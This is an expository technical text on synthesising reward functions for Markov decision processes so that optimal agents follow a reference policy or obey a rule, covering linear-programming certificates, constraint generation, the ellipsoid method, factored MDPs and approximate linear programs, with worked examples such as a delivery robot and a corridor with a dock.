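In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues use the same pair of linear programs when both the transition probabilities and the expert's occupancy measure must be estimated from N recorded trajectories. If the data cover the relevant states and actions, the expert's policy falls short of optimal by order √(|S||A|/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, under any reward in their estimated set. To avoid a reward of zero everywhere, they suggest choosing the reward that puts the largest gap between the expert and a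 poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

### A margin that grows with the departure

The exact method avoids the zero reward by requiring a fixed margin ε. A fixed margin doesn't work here because the Bellman inequalities cover all policies, including π₀ itself and those that differ from it only in states it never visits, and π₀ cannot outperform itself or those policies.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, let the margin grow with the size of the departure. In the simplest version, let l(s, a) be 0 if a is the action that π₀ takes in s and 1 otherwise. Then l · ρ(π) is the discounted number of times that π departs from π₀, and the requirement becomes

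R · ρ(π₀) ≥ R · ρ(π) + ε l · ρ(π) for every π.

To encode this, the designer adds ε l(s, a) to the reward in each Bellman inequality. A policy that departs from π₀ only in unvisited states may now do as well as π₀, but no better. The designer of the grid can therefore submit a single route and get a reward function, whereas the exact method returned failure for that input. However, a policy that departs from π₀ rarely or late only has to do slightly worse than π₀.

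With a full reward table, the solution is trivial because a reward of 1 for following π₀ and −1 for departing from it is enough. The program is useful when the reward must be a weighted sum of features or meet other requirements.

### A certificate for rules

Most designers start from a rule and have no single policy in mind. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the rule forbids action a in state s and 0 otherwise, so that c · ρ(π) is a policy's discounted number of violations. Let ν(s) be the probability of starting in s; with a fixed start state, ν · V is simply V(s₀). The designer chooses a threshold p above zero and wants every policy with at least p violations to score at most t. It is enough to find V and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

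V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + λ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a, and

ν · V − λp ≤ t.

The number λ is a bonus for breaking the rule. By the argument above, ν · V is at least the value of any policy π under the reward R + λc, which is R · ρ(π) + λ c · ρ(π). If π has at least p violations, this value is at least R · ρ(π) + λp, so R · ρ(π) ≤ ν · V − λp ≤ t.

The converse follows from linear-programming duality. The highest value that a violating policy can reach is the solution of a constrained MDP, an ordinary planning problem with an extra condition on the occupancy measure:

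maximise R · ρ subject to

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) − γ Σ₍s,a₎ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) = ν(s′) for every s′,

c · ρ ≥ p and ρ ≥ 0.

The dual program has a multiplier V(s′) for each equation and a multiplier λ for the violation condition. It minimises ν · V − λp subject to exactly the inequalities of the certificate. If some policy reaches p violations, the two programs have the same optimum, so a certificate exists whenever t is high enough to cover every violating policy. If no policy can reach p violations, the dual objective has no lower bound and a certificate exists for every t, as expected when there are no policies to exclude.

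The constraints are linear in R, V, λ and t, so the designer can solve for the reward too. The violation threshold p must be fixed in advance because it multiplies λ. She adds a known acceptable policy π₀, requires R · ρ(π₀) ≥ t + ε, bounds the rewards and maximises ε. If the maximum is positive, every policy with at least p violations falls short of the optimum by at least ε, so any optimal policy has fewer than p violations. Finding the smallest change to an existing reward is NP-hard, but she doesn't need to solve that problem because she accepts any reward that works.

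The grid's rule has another half: the agent must arrive. Let g(s, a) mark the moves into the far corner. A policy that never arrives has g · ρ(π) = 0, and a similar certificate, with its own function V′ and multiplier κ ≥ 0, keeps all such policies at or below t:

V′(s) ≥ R(s, a) − κ g(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V′(s′) and ν · V′ ≤ t.

The whole task now takes 803 inequalities and 604 unknowns, apart from the bounds on the rewards. An ordinary solver handles that at once.

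### What the threshold gives up

The designer would probably prefer to exclude every violation, however small, but she can't set p to zero, because every policy has at least zero violations and t would then have to cover the acceptable policies too.

A small p has its own drawback, because the certificate covers randomised policies as well as deterministic ones. Suppose a robot chooses once between a path worth 0.5, a detour worth 0.3 and a forbidden lawn worth −0.5. With p = 1, the certificate V = 0.5 and λ = 1 gives t = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and both permitted routes exceed t by at least 0.8. With p = 0.1, the same V and λ give t = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is the value of taking the path nine times in ten and the lawn once. The path's margin over t shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the detour falls below t even though no deterministic policy that crosses the lawn scores above −0.5.

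For deterministic policies, some threshold is always low enough, because there are finitely many of them and one has the smallest positive number of violations. In the grid, any policy that enters a hazard has at least 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0066 violations, so p = 0.0066 is nearly low enough and p = 0.0065 is safe. But a randomised policy can follow the shortest safe route and very rarely step into a nearby hazard, which earns almost as much as the shortest route's 0.42. The long safe routes earn far less. So the certificate can show that an optimal agent avoids the hazards, but at this threshold it can't show that every acceptable route beats every unacceptable one, as happens under the hand-written reward. If moves are random, the smallest positive violation may also be tiny, because a policy might reach a hazard only after a run of unlucky slips. If the designer then settles for a larger p, policies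 that violate the constraints this rarely could score above t.

Arrival does not have this difficulty, because a random mixture of policies that never arrive also never arrives. The condition g · ρ = 0 therefore needs no threshold.

If the task consists only of a rule about actions, the designer doesn't need a certificate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the full optimal set for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others makes exactly those policies optimal. The certificate becomes worthwhile when the agent must also reach a target state, or when the features can't express such a penalty.

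### Letting a planner choose the constraints

Duality needs one unknown per state and one inequality per state and action, which is infeasible for a robot with 10¹⁰ states. Even for smaller problems, general-purpose solvers can be a poor choice. Ratliff and colleagues report that their method often quickly solves path-planning problems that a generic quadratic-programming solver could not hold in memory.

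Constraint generation needs only a planner that can find a good policy for a given reward. Given a reference policy π₀, it works as follows.

1. Solve the synthesis program with a few constraints.
2. Give the planner the resulting reward, with ε l(s, a) added. It returns the policy π̂ that maximises w · μ(π) + ε l · ρ(π).
3. If this maximum is no larger than w · μ(π₀), stop. Otherwise add the constraint for π̂ and go back to step 1.

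The shortfall of the constraint for policy π is w · μ(π) + ε l · ρ(π) − w · μ(π₀). The last term is the same for every policy, so a planner that maximises the first two terms finds the most violated constraint, and one planning run checks all |A|^|S| constraints.

When the loop stops at step 3, the weights satisfy every constraint. They are also optimal for the program's objective, since adding constraints that already hold can't change the optimum. If step 1 has no solution, no weights satisfy the whole task. The loop must end because there are finitely many constraints and the planner never returns the same violated one twice: once the program contains the constraint for π̂, all later weights satisfy it. With an exact planner, the loop therefore preserves whatever soundness and completeness remain after restricting rewards to the chosen features.

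For an example, take a delivery robot that passes fifteen junctions. At each one it can keep to the path, cross a lawn or climb a flight of stairs, which makes 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 policies. Each minute costs one point. Crossing the lawn saves two minutes at five of the junctions and four minutes at the other ten, and the stairs always save three. The designer wants the robot to keep to the path, and any other policy must lose by at least one point for each junction where it leaves the path. She is looking for the penalties x per lawn and y per flight with the smallest sum. (Discounting would only clutter the sums.)

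In round 1, x = y = 0, and the planner adds the required margin of one point to the minutes saved. At the five junctions, the stairs gain 4 and the lawn 3; at the other ten, the lawn gains 5 and the stairs 4. The planner returns the policy that climbs five flights and crosses ten lawns, with a total shortfall of 5 × 4 + 10 × 5 = 70. The new constraint is 10x + 5y ≥ 70, and the solution that minimises the objective is x = 7, y = 0.

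In round 2, lawns no longer give a net gain, but each flight of stairs still gains 4 points. The planner returns the policy that climbs all fifteen flights, which adds the constraint 15y ≥ 60. The smallest allowed penalties are now x = 5 and y = 4.

In round 3, the lawn gains 3 − 5 = −2 at five junctions and 5 − 5 = 0 at ten, and the stairs gain 4 − 4 = 0. No policy has a shortfall, so the loop stops.

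Two constraints out of more than fourteen million were enough to determine the weights. The junctions in this example don't interact, so one can see by inspection that x must be at least 5 and y at least 4. In a real map they do interact, and a planner is needed to find the worst combination.

### How many rounds?

Finite termination is a weak promise when the number of policies has sixty digits. The ellipsoid method gives a much better one.

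A separation oracle is a procedure that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the point violates. Huang and colleagues build one from a single planner call. Their constraints require the expert's policy to be within a set amount of optimal, so the oracle finds the best policy under the proposed weights and compares it with the expert's.

The ellipsoid method starts with a ball that contains all the candidate weights and passes its centre to the oracle. If the centre violates a constraint, all suitable weights lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The method encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeats. With d weights, each round divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). So if the first ball has radius 1 and the suitable weights contain a ball of radius r, the method finds some of them within about 2d(d + 1) ln(1/r)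 rounds. For 20 features and r = 0.001, this is 840 × 6.9, or roughly 5,800 planner calls. The formula doesn't depend on the number of policies or states, although the number of states affects how long each call takes.

The radius r shrinks in proportion to the best margin, and halving r adds only about 580 rounds. If the method uses all its rounds without finding suitable weights, then the set of suitable weights contains no ball of radius r. This doesn't quite prove that no suitable weights exist, but if they do, the task has almost no margin.

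Huang and colleagues warn that the ellipsoid method can be slow in practice despite its polynomial bound. For their own problem, finding the policy with the best worst case, they offer an alternative whose error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. It runs faster but is much less precise for the same number of rounds.

Loops that solve the program again in each round, like the one for the delivery robot, are called cutting-plane methods. Researchers have studied them most closely for support vector machines, whose quadratic programs have the same form as maximum-margin reward synthesis with slack. Joachims, Finley and Yu, in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, give a version whose running time for linear machines grows linearly with the number of training examples. In reward synthesis, an example would be an environment together with its reference policy.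 The first analysis bounded the number of rounds needed to come within τ of the best objective at order 1/τ², and a later one lowered the bound to order 1/τ. People expected a further improvement because the methods were so fast on practical problems, but Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Rate of Convergence of Cutting Plane Methods*, constructed counterexamples that rule one out in general.

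So to be ten times as accurate, a designer may need ten times as many rounds of cutting planes, whereas the ellipsoid method would need only a fixed number more. Cutting planes are still usually the right method to start with, since the lower bound describes the worst cases. But τ measures the objective, which combines the length of the weight vector with the total slack. If she stops early, the objective may be near its minimum while a requirement she cares about still fails.

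### Maximum-margin planning without a list of constraints

Ratliff and colleagues wanted a mobile robot to plan routes as a person would, given a few example paths on a map. Their quadratic program minimises the length of the weight vector plus a penalty on slack, and requires each example path to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths. They use duality to reduce the program to one constraint per state-action pair in each example. But they solve it by another method, because even the compact program is at least as hard as the linear program for a single MDP.

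The method starts like constraint generation, with the planner finding the best path under the current weights plus the loss. The update then moves the weights a short way towards the feature totals of the example and away from those of the planner's path, shrinks the weights slightly, and discards the constraint. This is a subgradient method, the counterpart of gradient descent for functions with corners. With a small constant step, the weights approach a region around the optimum at a geometric rate but may never settle on it. They do converge to the optimum if the steps shrink over time, though more slowly.

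From a single example path on a satellite image, the method learned costs that kept the planner on the road in a different part of the map. From another example, it learned costs that kept the planner hidden among the trees. In a second experiment, with laser data from a helicopter, Ratliff and colleagues compared the method with a classifier trained to predict the next move. The classifier was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete paths matched the examples poorly. Costs that a trainer set by labelling regions of the map also led to clearly worse paths. These results are good evidence that a planner inside the training loop helps with long routes, but they don't show that the learned costs satisfy every constraint, since slack lets any of them fail and some of the learned paths did differ from the example. The method is also incomplete, because it keeps no list of constraints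 and so can never prove that a task is infeasible.

### A planner that is only nearly right

Suppose that the planner is accurate to α: the policy π̂ that it returns comes within α of the highest possible w · μ(π) + ε l · ρ(π). If the loop stops because π̂ satisfies its constraint, then for every policy π

w · μ(π) + ε l · ρ(π) ≤ w · μ(π̂) + ε l · ρ(π̂) + α ≤ w · μ(π₀) + α.

So the weights satisfy every constraint to within α. The errors don't accumulate over the rounds, because only the planner's last answer matters. A designer who needs the full margin can raise the required margin by α in step 3 and in every constraint she adds.

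Even with an inaccurate planner, a program without a solution still proves that the task is infeasible with these features, because each constraint in the program is a requirement of the task, however the planner found it. This holds only if the feature expectations are exact. If α has been added to the constraints, the proof shows infeasibility only for the larger margin.

α is measured in units of value, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. For the delivery robot, a policy that leaves the path once must lose by one point. With α = 0.5, the designer can be sure of a margin of half a point, but with α = 2 she can't rule out that the robot prefers the lawn. In the grid, the hand-written reward separates acceptable from unacceptable policies by about 0.006 on a scale where values can reach 20, so a planner accurate to one per cent of that scale is too inaccurate to separate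 them reliably. α must also be a proven bound, because a reinforcement-learning agent whose score has stopped improving may be close to the optimum or far below it, and the derivation gives no way to tell which.

Sets of acceptable policies need a different oracle, one that returns the best unacceptable policy. The ordinary planner returns the best policy overall, which may well be acceptable. For violations above a threshold, the designer can solve the constrained MDP from the rule certificate, though its solution may be a randomised policy. That program has |S||A| unknowns, which is the size she wanted to avoid.

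### Problems with structure

Some problems with far more than 10¹⁰ states have a compact description. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an administrator who looks after m computers, each either working or broken. At each step she can reboot one machine or do nothing. A machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour in the network has failed. There are 2ᵐ states and m + 1 actions, so there are (m + 1)2ᵐ Bellman inequalities. But each machine's condition at the next step depends only on its own condition and its neighbours', which makes this a factored MDP.

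Suppose that V is a sum of functions that each look at one or two machines, and that the reward is too. Then the expected next value is also a sum of small functions, and for each action the 2ᵐ inequalities together require that

0 ≥ maxₓ Σⱼ fⱼ(x),

where x is the state and each fⱼ depends on a few of its variables.

Variable elimination computes such a maximum without trying every state. With four machines, for example, the sum might be f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₁, x₃) + f₃(x₂, x₄) + f₄(x₃, x₄). Only the last two terms involve x₄, so for each combination of x₂ and x₃, the algorithm records the larger of the two possible values of f₃ + f₄ as e₁(x₂, x₃). This eliminates x₄, and the algorithm then eliminates x₃, x₂ and x₁ in the same way. Guestrin and colleagues count 23 arithmetic operations for this example, against 63 for trying every state.

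In the synthesis program the weights are still unknown, so nobody can compute these maxima beforehand. Guestrin and colleagues replace each entry of e₁ with a new unknown, u(x₂, x₃), and require

u(x₂, x₃) ≥ f₃(x₂, x₄) + f₄(x₃, x₄) for both values of x₄.

They do the same at each later step and require the final unknown to be at most zero. The new inequalities are equivalent to the old ones. If the original maximum is at most zero, setting every u to the true maximum satisfies them. Conversely, if the new inequalities hold, chaining together those that match any given state's values shows that the final unknown is at least the sum of the fⱼ in that state, so the sum can't exceed zero.

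For four machines in a ring, the compact construction isn't worth using, since it has 204 equations and inequalities against 80 in the direct version. But its size grows only with the square of the number of machines. With 20 machines, the direct version has 22 million inequalities, while the compact one should have about 5,000. Guestrin and colleagues solved planning problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

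They take the reward as given, but in synthesis it is unknown. The weights on reward features enter these inequalities just as the weights in V do, so the construction still works as long as each feature depends on only a few variables. The same is true of the term λc in the rule certificate. Elimination can also serve as an oracle for constraint generation. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) uses it to test a proposed set of weights and, if they fail, to find a state whose inequality they violate, so the loop adds states instead of policies.

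The cost of elimination depends on the network. It is exponential in the induced width, the largest number of variables that an intermediate function has to consider together. The induced width is two for a ring of any number of machines, but at least 100 for a square mesh of 100 by 100 machines, which would require a table with at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries, too many to compute. Some problems have no good elimination order, and finding the best order is NP-hard, although heuristics work well on many practical networks. The designer also has to supply the feature expectations of π₀, which she may only be able to estimate by simulation.

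Restricting V to a chosen sum of small functions can also exclude suitable rewards. Guestrin and colleagues point out that the true optimal values need not break up this way, even in very simple factored problems. If the program finds a V of the required form, the proof that π₀ beats every other policy still holds, because any V that satisfies the Bellman inequalities will do. If it finds none, a suitable reward may still exist.

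## How does approximate linear programming shrink the value constraints?

The Bellman inequalities replace an exponential number of policy constraints, but they introduce an unknown value for every state, and the robot with ten sensors has 10¹⁰ states. Guestrin and colleagues avoided having so many unknowns in factored problems by writing the value function as a sum of small functions. Applying the same restriction in any MDP leads to the approximate linear program (ALP).

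### From one unknown per state to a few weights

Suppose for now that the reward is known. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. These optimal values solve the linear program

minimise c · V subject to

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a,

where c gives each state a positive weight. V* satisfies the inequalities, and it is the smallest function that does, as Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari (2017), in *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, recall. Making V as small as the inequalities permit therefore gives V*, whatever the weights.

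For the ALP, the designer chooses k basis functions of the state, such as a constant, the distance to the goal and the charge left in the battery. Let Φ be the matrix with one row per state and one column per basis function, and let β be a vector of k weights. The ALP replaces V with Φβ:

minimise c · Φβ subject to

(Φβ)(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) (Φβ)(s′) for every s and a.

The number of unknowns falls from |S| to k, but all |S||A| inequalities remain. The weights c now affect the solution, because the basis functions usually can't match V* everywhere and c determines where the fit should be closest.

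Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed this program in 1985. Almost two decades later, de Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, developed error bounds for it. The simplest one assumes that c is a probability distribution and that constants lie in the span of the basis, meaning that some choice of β gives every state the same value. The solution β̃ then satisfies

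Σₛ c(s) |V*(s) − (Φβ̃)(s)| ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] · min over β of maxₛ |V*(s) − (Φβ)(s)|.

The left side is the average error of the ALP's solution, weighted by c. The minimum on the right, which we call e, is the largest error in any state under the best choice of β. It depends on the basis and the MDP, so no algorithm can reduce it without changing the basis. The factor 2/(1 − γ) arises because the solution must satisfy the inequalities.

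The proof uses the constant to turn a close approximation of V* into one that satisfies every Bellman inequality. The β that achieves e may give values that are e too low in one state and e too high in the states that follow, which can break an inequality by up to (1 + γ)e. Adding a constant κ to every value raises the left side of each inequality by κ and the right side by only γκ, a net gain of (1 − γ)κ. All the inequalities therefore hold when κ = (1 + γ)e/(1 − γ). The raised function is at most e + κ = 2e/(1 − γ) above V*, and the ALP's solution is at least as close on average. Without a constant in the span, the ALP may have no solution.

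For γ = 0.99 the factor is 200. De Farias and Van Roy call this bound very loose and note that e is typically huge in large problems. Their main result allows large errors in remote states. It uses a positive function v in the span for which, whatever the action taken in state s, γ times the expected v of the next state is at most σ v(s), for some σ below 1. The bound then divides each state's error by v(s) and replaces the factor with 2(c · v)/(1 − σ). Setting v = 1 gives back the simple bound. De Farias and Van Roy minimise costs, so their approximations lie below the optimal values; the signs here are reversed for rewards.

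One of their examples is a queue that holds up to N − 1 jobs and tends to shrink. Its cost is the square of its length x. The true values contain a term in x that the basis functions 1 and x² lack, so the worst error grows in proportion to N. But with v(x) = x² + 2/(1 − γ), the second bound stays below a fixed number however large N is.

### Solving for the reward as well

In synthesis the reward is unknown too. Let it be w · φ(s, a), with d features, and let π₀ be an acceptable policy with feature expectations μ(π₀). The joint program minimises η over w, β and η, subject to

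(Φβ)(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) (Φβ)(s′) for every s and a,

ν · Φβ ≤ w · μ(π₀) + η,

and a normalisation of w. As before, ν is the distribution of the start state. It is still a linear program, and with 20 reward features and 30 basis functions it has 51 unknowns, however many states there are. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) uses a close relative, in which both the cost and the value function are weighted sums of basis functions.

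The designer can exclude a reward of zero everywhere by using a linear normalisation or by adding ε l(s, a) to the right side of each Bellman inequality, where l marks departures from π₀.

Choosing c is easier here than in planning. A planner uses Φβ to pick actions, and the resulting loss depends on the errors in the states that the resulting policy visits. So c should reflect those states, but they are unknown until the program has been solved. The designer already has her policy and needs Φβ only as an upper bound on the value from the start, so she can set c = ν.

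### A poor basis can't make a bad reward pass

The Bellman inequalities make V a ceiling on the value of every policy π:

ν · V ≥ R · ρ(π).

The earlier argument for this used only the inequalities, so it also holds for V = Φβ with any basis. If the program returns w, β and η, then for every policy π

w · μ(π) ≤ ν · Φβ ≤ w · μ(π₀) + η,

and π₀ is η-optimal: no policy beats it by more than η. A poor basis gives a ceiling that is too high, never one that is too low. It can make the designer reject a reward that works, but it can't make her accept one under which π₀ falls more than η short.

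The approximation can exclude a good reward in two ways. The basis may contain no function that lies just above V*, or it may contain one that violates a Bellman inequality. The second case is possible because satisfying the inequalities is sufficient but not necessary for a function to be an upper bound on V*. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Sum of Squares Programming* (2012) makes the same point about the corresponding lower bound for costs.

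Suppose π₀ is optimal under some permitted w and the basis, which includes a constant, fits the optimal values to within e in every state. With c = ν, the error bound then puts the ceiling at most 2e/(1 − γ) above the value of π₀, so the program finds an η no larger than that. For γ = 0.99 and a required η of 0.1, a fit to within 0.0005 is enough. If the program can't get η down to 0.1, it follows only that no permitted reward that makes π₀ optimal has optimal values that the basis fits that closely, which is a much weaker conclusion than completeness would give.

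It is also worth being clear about what η-optimality means for behaviour. If π₀ is within η of the best value, the best policy may still be something the designer would hate. Adding ε l(s, a) to the inequalities deals with this, because then

w · μ(π) + ε l · ρ(π) ≤ w · μ(π₀) + η for every π.

An agent that maximises the reward earns at least w · μ(π₀), so its discounted number of departures from π₀ is at most η/ε. With ε = 1 and η = 0.02, this bound is 0.02.

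The certificate for rules guarantees that every policy with at least p discounted violations scores at most t. Its proof also uses only the inequalities, so the bound still holds when Φβ replaces V. A poor basis can only raise t, which reduces the margin ε because the acceptable policy must score t + ε. The designer rejects the reward if no positive margin is left. The certificate for policies that never arrive, which has its own weights β′, remains valid for the same reason.

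### When the inequalities hold only approximately

Now suppose that Φβ breaks some of the inequalities, each by at most ζ. It then satisfies all of them for a reward that is lower by ζ in every state and action. Lowering the reward in this way lowers every policy's value by ζ/(1 − γ), so

R · ρ(π) ≤ ν · Φβ + ζ/(1 − γ),

and the certified gap grows from η to η + ζ/(1 − γ). The threshold t for violating policies rises by the same amount. For γ = 0.99 the increase is 100ζ. An error of 0.01 per inequality, one per cent of the largest reward on a scale of −1 to 1, adds 1 to the gap.

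This amplification can occur even with a single state. If the agent earns 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the state's value is 100. Suppose V = 99. The inequality requires V to be at least 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01, so V violates it by only 0.01 but understates the value by 1. The 0.01 error recurs at every step, so its discounted total is 100 times as large.

The numerical tolerance of a linear-programming solver is rarely a concern, since a tolerance of one millionth adds only 0.0001. Inequalities that the designer leaves out can be a concern, because the program does not limit how badly Φβ violates them. In the hundred-cell grid, with γ = 0.95 and a margin of 0.006, violations of 0.0003 could use up the whole margin.

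### A corridor with a dock

A robot starts four cells from its charging dock. At each step it can advance one cell or wait, until it reaches the dock, where it stays and earns nothing more. The reward is 1 for the move into the dock, and γ is 0.9. The policy π₀ always advances, which is optimal. V* is 0 at the dock and 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 at distances of one, two, three and four cells.

| Basis functions | Best possible worst error e | 2e/(1 − γ) | Ceiling at the start | Certified η |
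|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 9.27 |
| Constant, distance | 0.409 | 8.18 | 4 | 3.27 |
| Constant, distance, dock indicator | 0.00483 | 0.097 | 0.75 | 0.021 |

With only a constant, the dock has the same value as the cell beside it. The move into the dock then requires V ≥ 1 + 0.9V, or V ≥ 10, as if the robot could collect the arrival reward at every step. Adding the distance helps less than one might expect, because the cell beside the dock must be worth more than the dock. A straight line then has to keep rising with distance, while the true values fall. With an indicator for the dock, the line no longer has to fit the dock's value, and the ceiling drops to 0.75, close to the true 0.729. A designer who requires η ≤ 0.1 accepts the reward with the third basis but rejects the same reward with the other two, even though π₀ is exactly optimal under it.

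Even the good basis introduces some error. The straight line from 1 at the first cell to 0.729 at the fourth, the start, is exact at the start and above V* at the cells in between. But the line gives the third cell 0.819, and 0.9 × 0.819 = 0.737 is more than 0.729, so the line violates the inequality for advancing from the start by about 0.0084. If the designer used this line and applied the correction for ζ, she could certify only η = 0.084, which is worse than the 0.021 that the program finds.

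Suppose next that the reward has a second feature, equal to 1 when the robot waits anywhere but at the dock, and that each wait must lower the robot's return by at least ε = 1. Both weights may range from −1 to 1. With only the constant as its basis, the joint program now sets the arrival weight to 0 and the waiting weight to −1. An optimal robot then never waits, and all the optimal values are zero. A constant fits them exactly, so η = 0. The joint program is therefore biased towards rewards with simple value functions, and when it fails, a new reward feature may help as much as a new basis function.

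A designer who doesn't know which basis functions to choose can draw them at random. Pakiman (2020), in *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs*, gives a high-probability bound on the worst error. The bound falls as one over the square root of the number of random functions, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Which variants keep the ceiling?

In planning, restricting the approximation to one side of V* often causes problems. Petrik, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes*, note that ALPs have often done worse in practice than other approximate methods. A few unusual states that the agent rarely visits can push the whole approximation away from V*. Several variants therefore loosen the inequalities, but synthesis needs them to hold.

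The smoothed ALP gives every state a slack variable and limits or penalises the average slack. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, show that for the queue described above with the basis functions 1 and x, the older guarantee for the ALP grows at least in proportion to N, while theirs stays bounded. Theirs does so because it allows any weighting function v, including ones outside the span of the basis functions. In Tetris, their controllers improved on the ALP's by an order of magnitude. But the average slack is taken over the states that an optimal policy visits, and the bound assumes that these are known.

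Desai and colleagues also prove a lemma that bounds how far Φβ can fall below V*. In reward notation, the shortfall is at most the sum, over all states, of the slack in each state times the optimal policy's discounted visits to it. A designer can't use this bound directly, because the optimal policy depends on the reward she is still looking for and may be an unacceptable policy that spends its time where the slack is largest. She has to use the worst-case bound, which is the largest slack divided by 1 − γ.

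The linearly relaxed ALP replaces the |S||A| inequalities with m weighted sums of them. Its error bound doesn't depend on how often the optimal policy visits each state. If the program instead keeps only the inequalities of selected states, every other state's vector of basis-function values must be a combination of the selected states' vectors with non-negative weights. When the basis divides the states into k separate blocks, one state per block is enough. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find that no state can be left out when the basis functions are 1, s and s², where s is the state's number.

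In an earlier version of the method, Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A Generalized Reduced Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the solution need no longer satisfy the original inequalities. A surplus in one can offset a shortfall in another. If the corridor is lengthened to 20 cells, including the dock, and the basis is a constant, the 20 inequalities for advancing add up to 20V ≥ 1 + 18V. This permits V = 0.5, although a robot that starts beside the dock earns 1. The error bound can't restore the certificate, because it includes the distance from V* to the basis, which the designer doesn't know.

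Petrik and colleagues take a different approach and tighten the ALP. Their L1-regularised version requires the absolute values of the weights in β, apart from the constant's, to add up to at most B. As long as all the Bellman inequalities are present, the ceiling is as valid as before, though it may be higher. In return, the designer can offer a large set of basis functions without overfitting, and the program limits how badly Φβ can break an inequality that she leaves out. If every state is within a distance δ of one whose inequalities she includes, the violation is at most

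ζ = δKᵣ + δB(K_Φ + γK_T),

where the three constants limit how fast rewards, basis functions and transition probabilities change from state to state. This is the number that the correction ζ/(1 − γ) needs. In the joint program Kᵣ depends on w, but an L1 bound on w keeps it below the largest rate of change of any reward feature.

However, with δ = 0.01, B = 5, γ = 0.99 and all three constants equal to 1, ζ is about 0.11 and the certified gap grows by 11. Reducing this increase to 0.1 requires the states to be about 110 times closer together. With ten sensors, that means more than 10²⁰ times as many states.

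The dual ALP approximates occupancy measures instead of values. In *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2018) study the average cost per step, where the occupancy measure is the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. They write this measure as a known distribution plus a weighted sum of features. If every policy settles quickly into its long-run behaviour, their algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the best one the features can express, in time that doesn't depend on the number of states.

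A dual ALP restricts the occupancy measures, which leaves out some policies, so the best value it finds is a lower bound on V*. This is dangerous for synthesis because a designer who mistook it for an upper bound could accept a bad reward when the features can't express the policy that exploits it. The lower bound is useful for rejecting rewards. If the dual program finds a genuine occupancy measure that breaks the rule and outscores π₀, the reward is bad, whatever the features. Running both the primal and dual ALPs bounds V* from both sides, and a wide gap between the bounds suggests a poor basis.

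### Most of the inequalities are still there

If the robot with ten sensors has four actions, the joint program has 51 unknowns and 4 × 10¹⁰ Bellman inequalities. Variable elimination can compress the inequalities if the problem is factored and its network is simple. Otherwise the program is still too large to write down.

But nearly all the inequalities are redundant. A linear program with 51 unknowns needs at most about 51 of its constraints to fix the optimum, just as two were enough for the delivery robot's penalties. The designer doesn't know which ones, but experience in planning suggests that she may not have to. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, de Farias and Van Roy controlled a network of eight queues with an ALP of 47 unknowns. They imposed the inequalities for only 5,000 randomly sampled states, and the resulting policy averaged over 10 per cent fewer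 jobs in the network than the best of three standard rules. That is a good result for planning, where the policy can be judged by running it. A designer who wants a certificate also has to know whether the inequalities outside the sample hold.

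## How many constraints must be sampled, and what does the sample prove?

A random sample of inequalities can bound the share of all inequalities that fail, measured under the sampling distribution, but it can't show that every unsampled one holds. A *scenario program* is a convex program that imposes only a random sample of its constraints. The *violation probability* of its solution is the chance that the solution breaks a new constraint drawn from the same distribution. Two theorems give a number of draws that is enough to keep this probability low, though what they guarantee depends on what the designer samples.

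### Inequalities, policies or trajectories

In the joint program for rewards and values, she samples state-action pairs, and each pair contributes its Bellman inequality. Each draw requires one evaluation of the features and basis functions, plus their expected values at the next state, which is quick if each action has few possible outcomes. She has no judgements to make, because she has already supplied a policy or a rule. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) samples inequalities of this kind for a task much like the grid's, in which the agent must reach a target within a time limit without leaving a safe set. The paper's states and actions are continuous, so there are infinitely many inequalities.

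She can also sample pairs of policies, one acceptable and one unacceptable. Each draw requires computing two vectors of feature expectations, either by solving two systems of |S| equations or by running many simulations. Acceptable policies may also be hard to find by chance. In an empty grid of a hundred cells, a policy that picks every action uniformly at random follows one of the shortest routes with probability 48,620/4¹⁸, or about 7 in ten million. She has to construct acceptable policies another way, such as by planning safe routes with random weights on the moves, and the guarantee then covers only policies this procedure produces.

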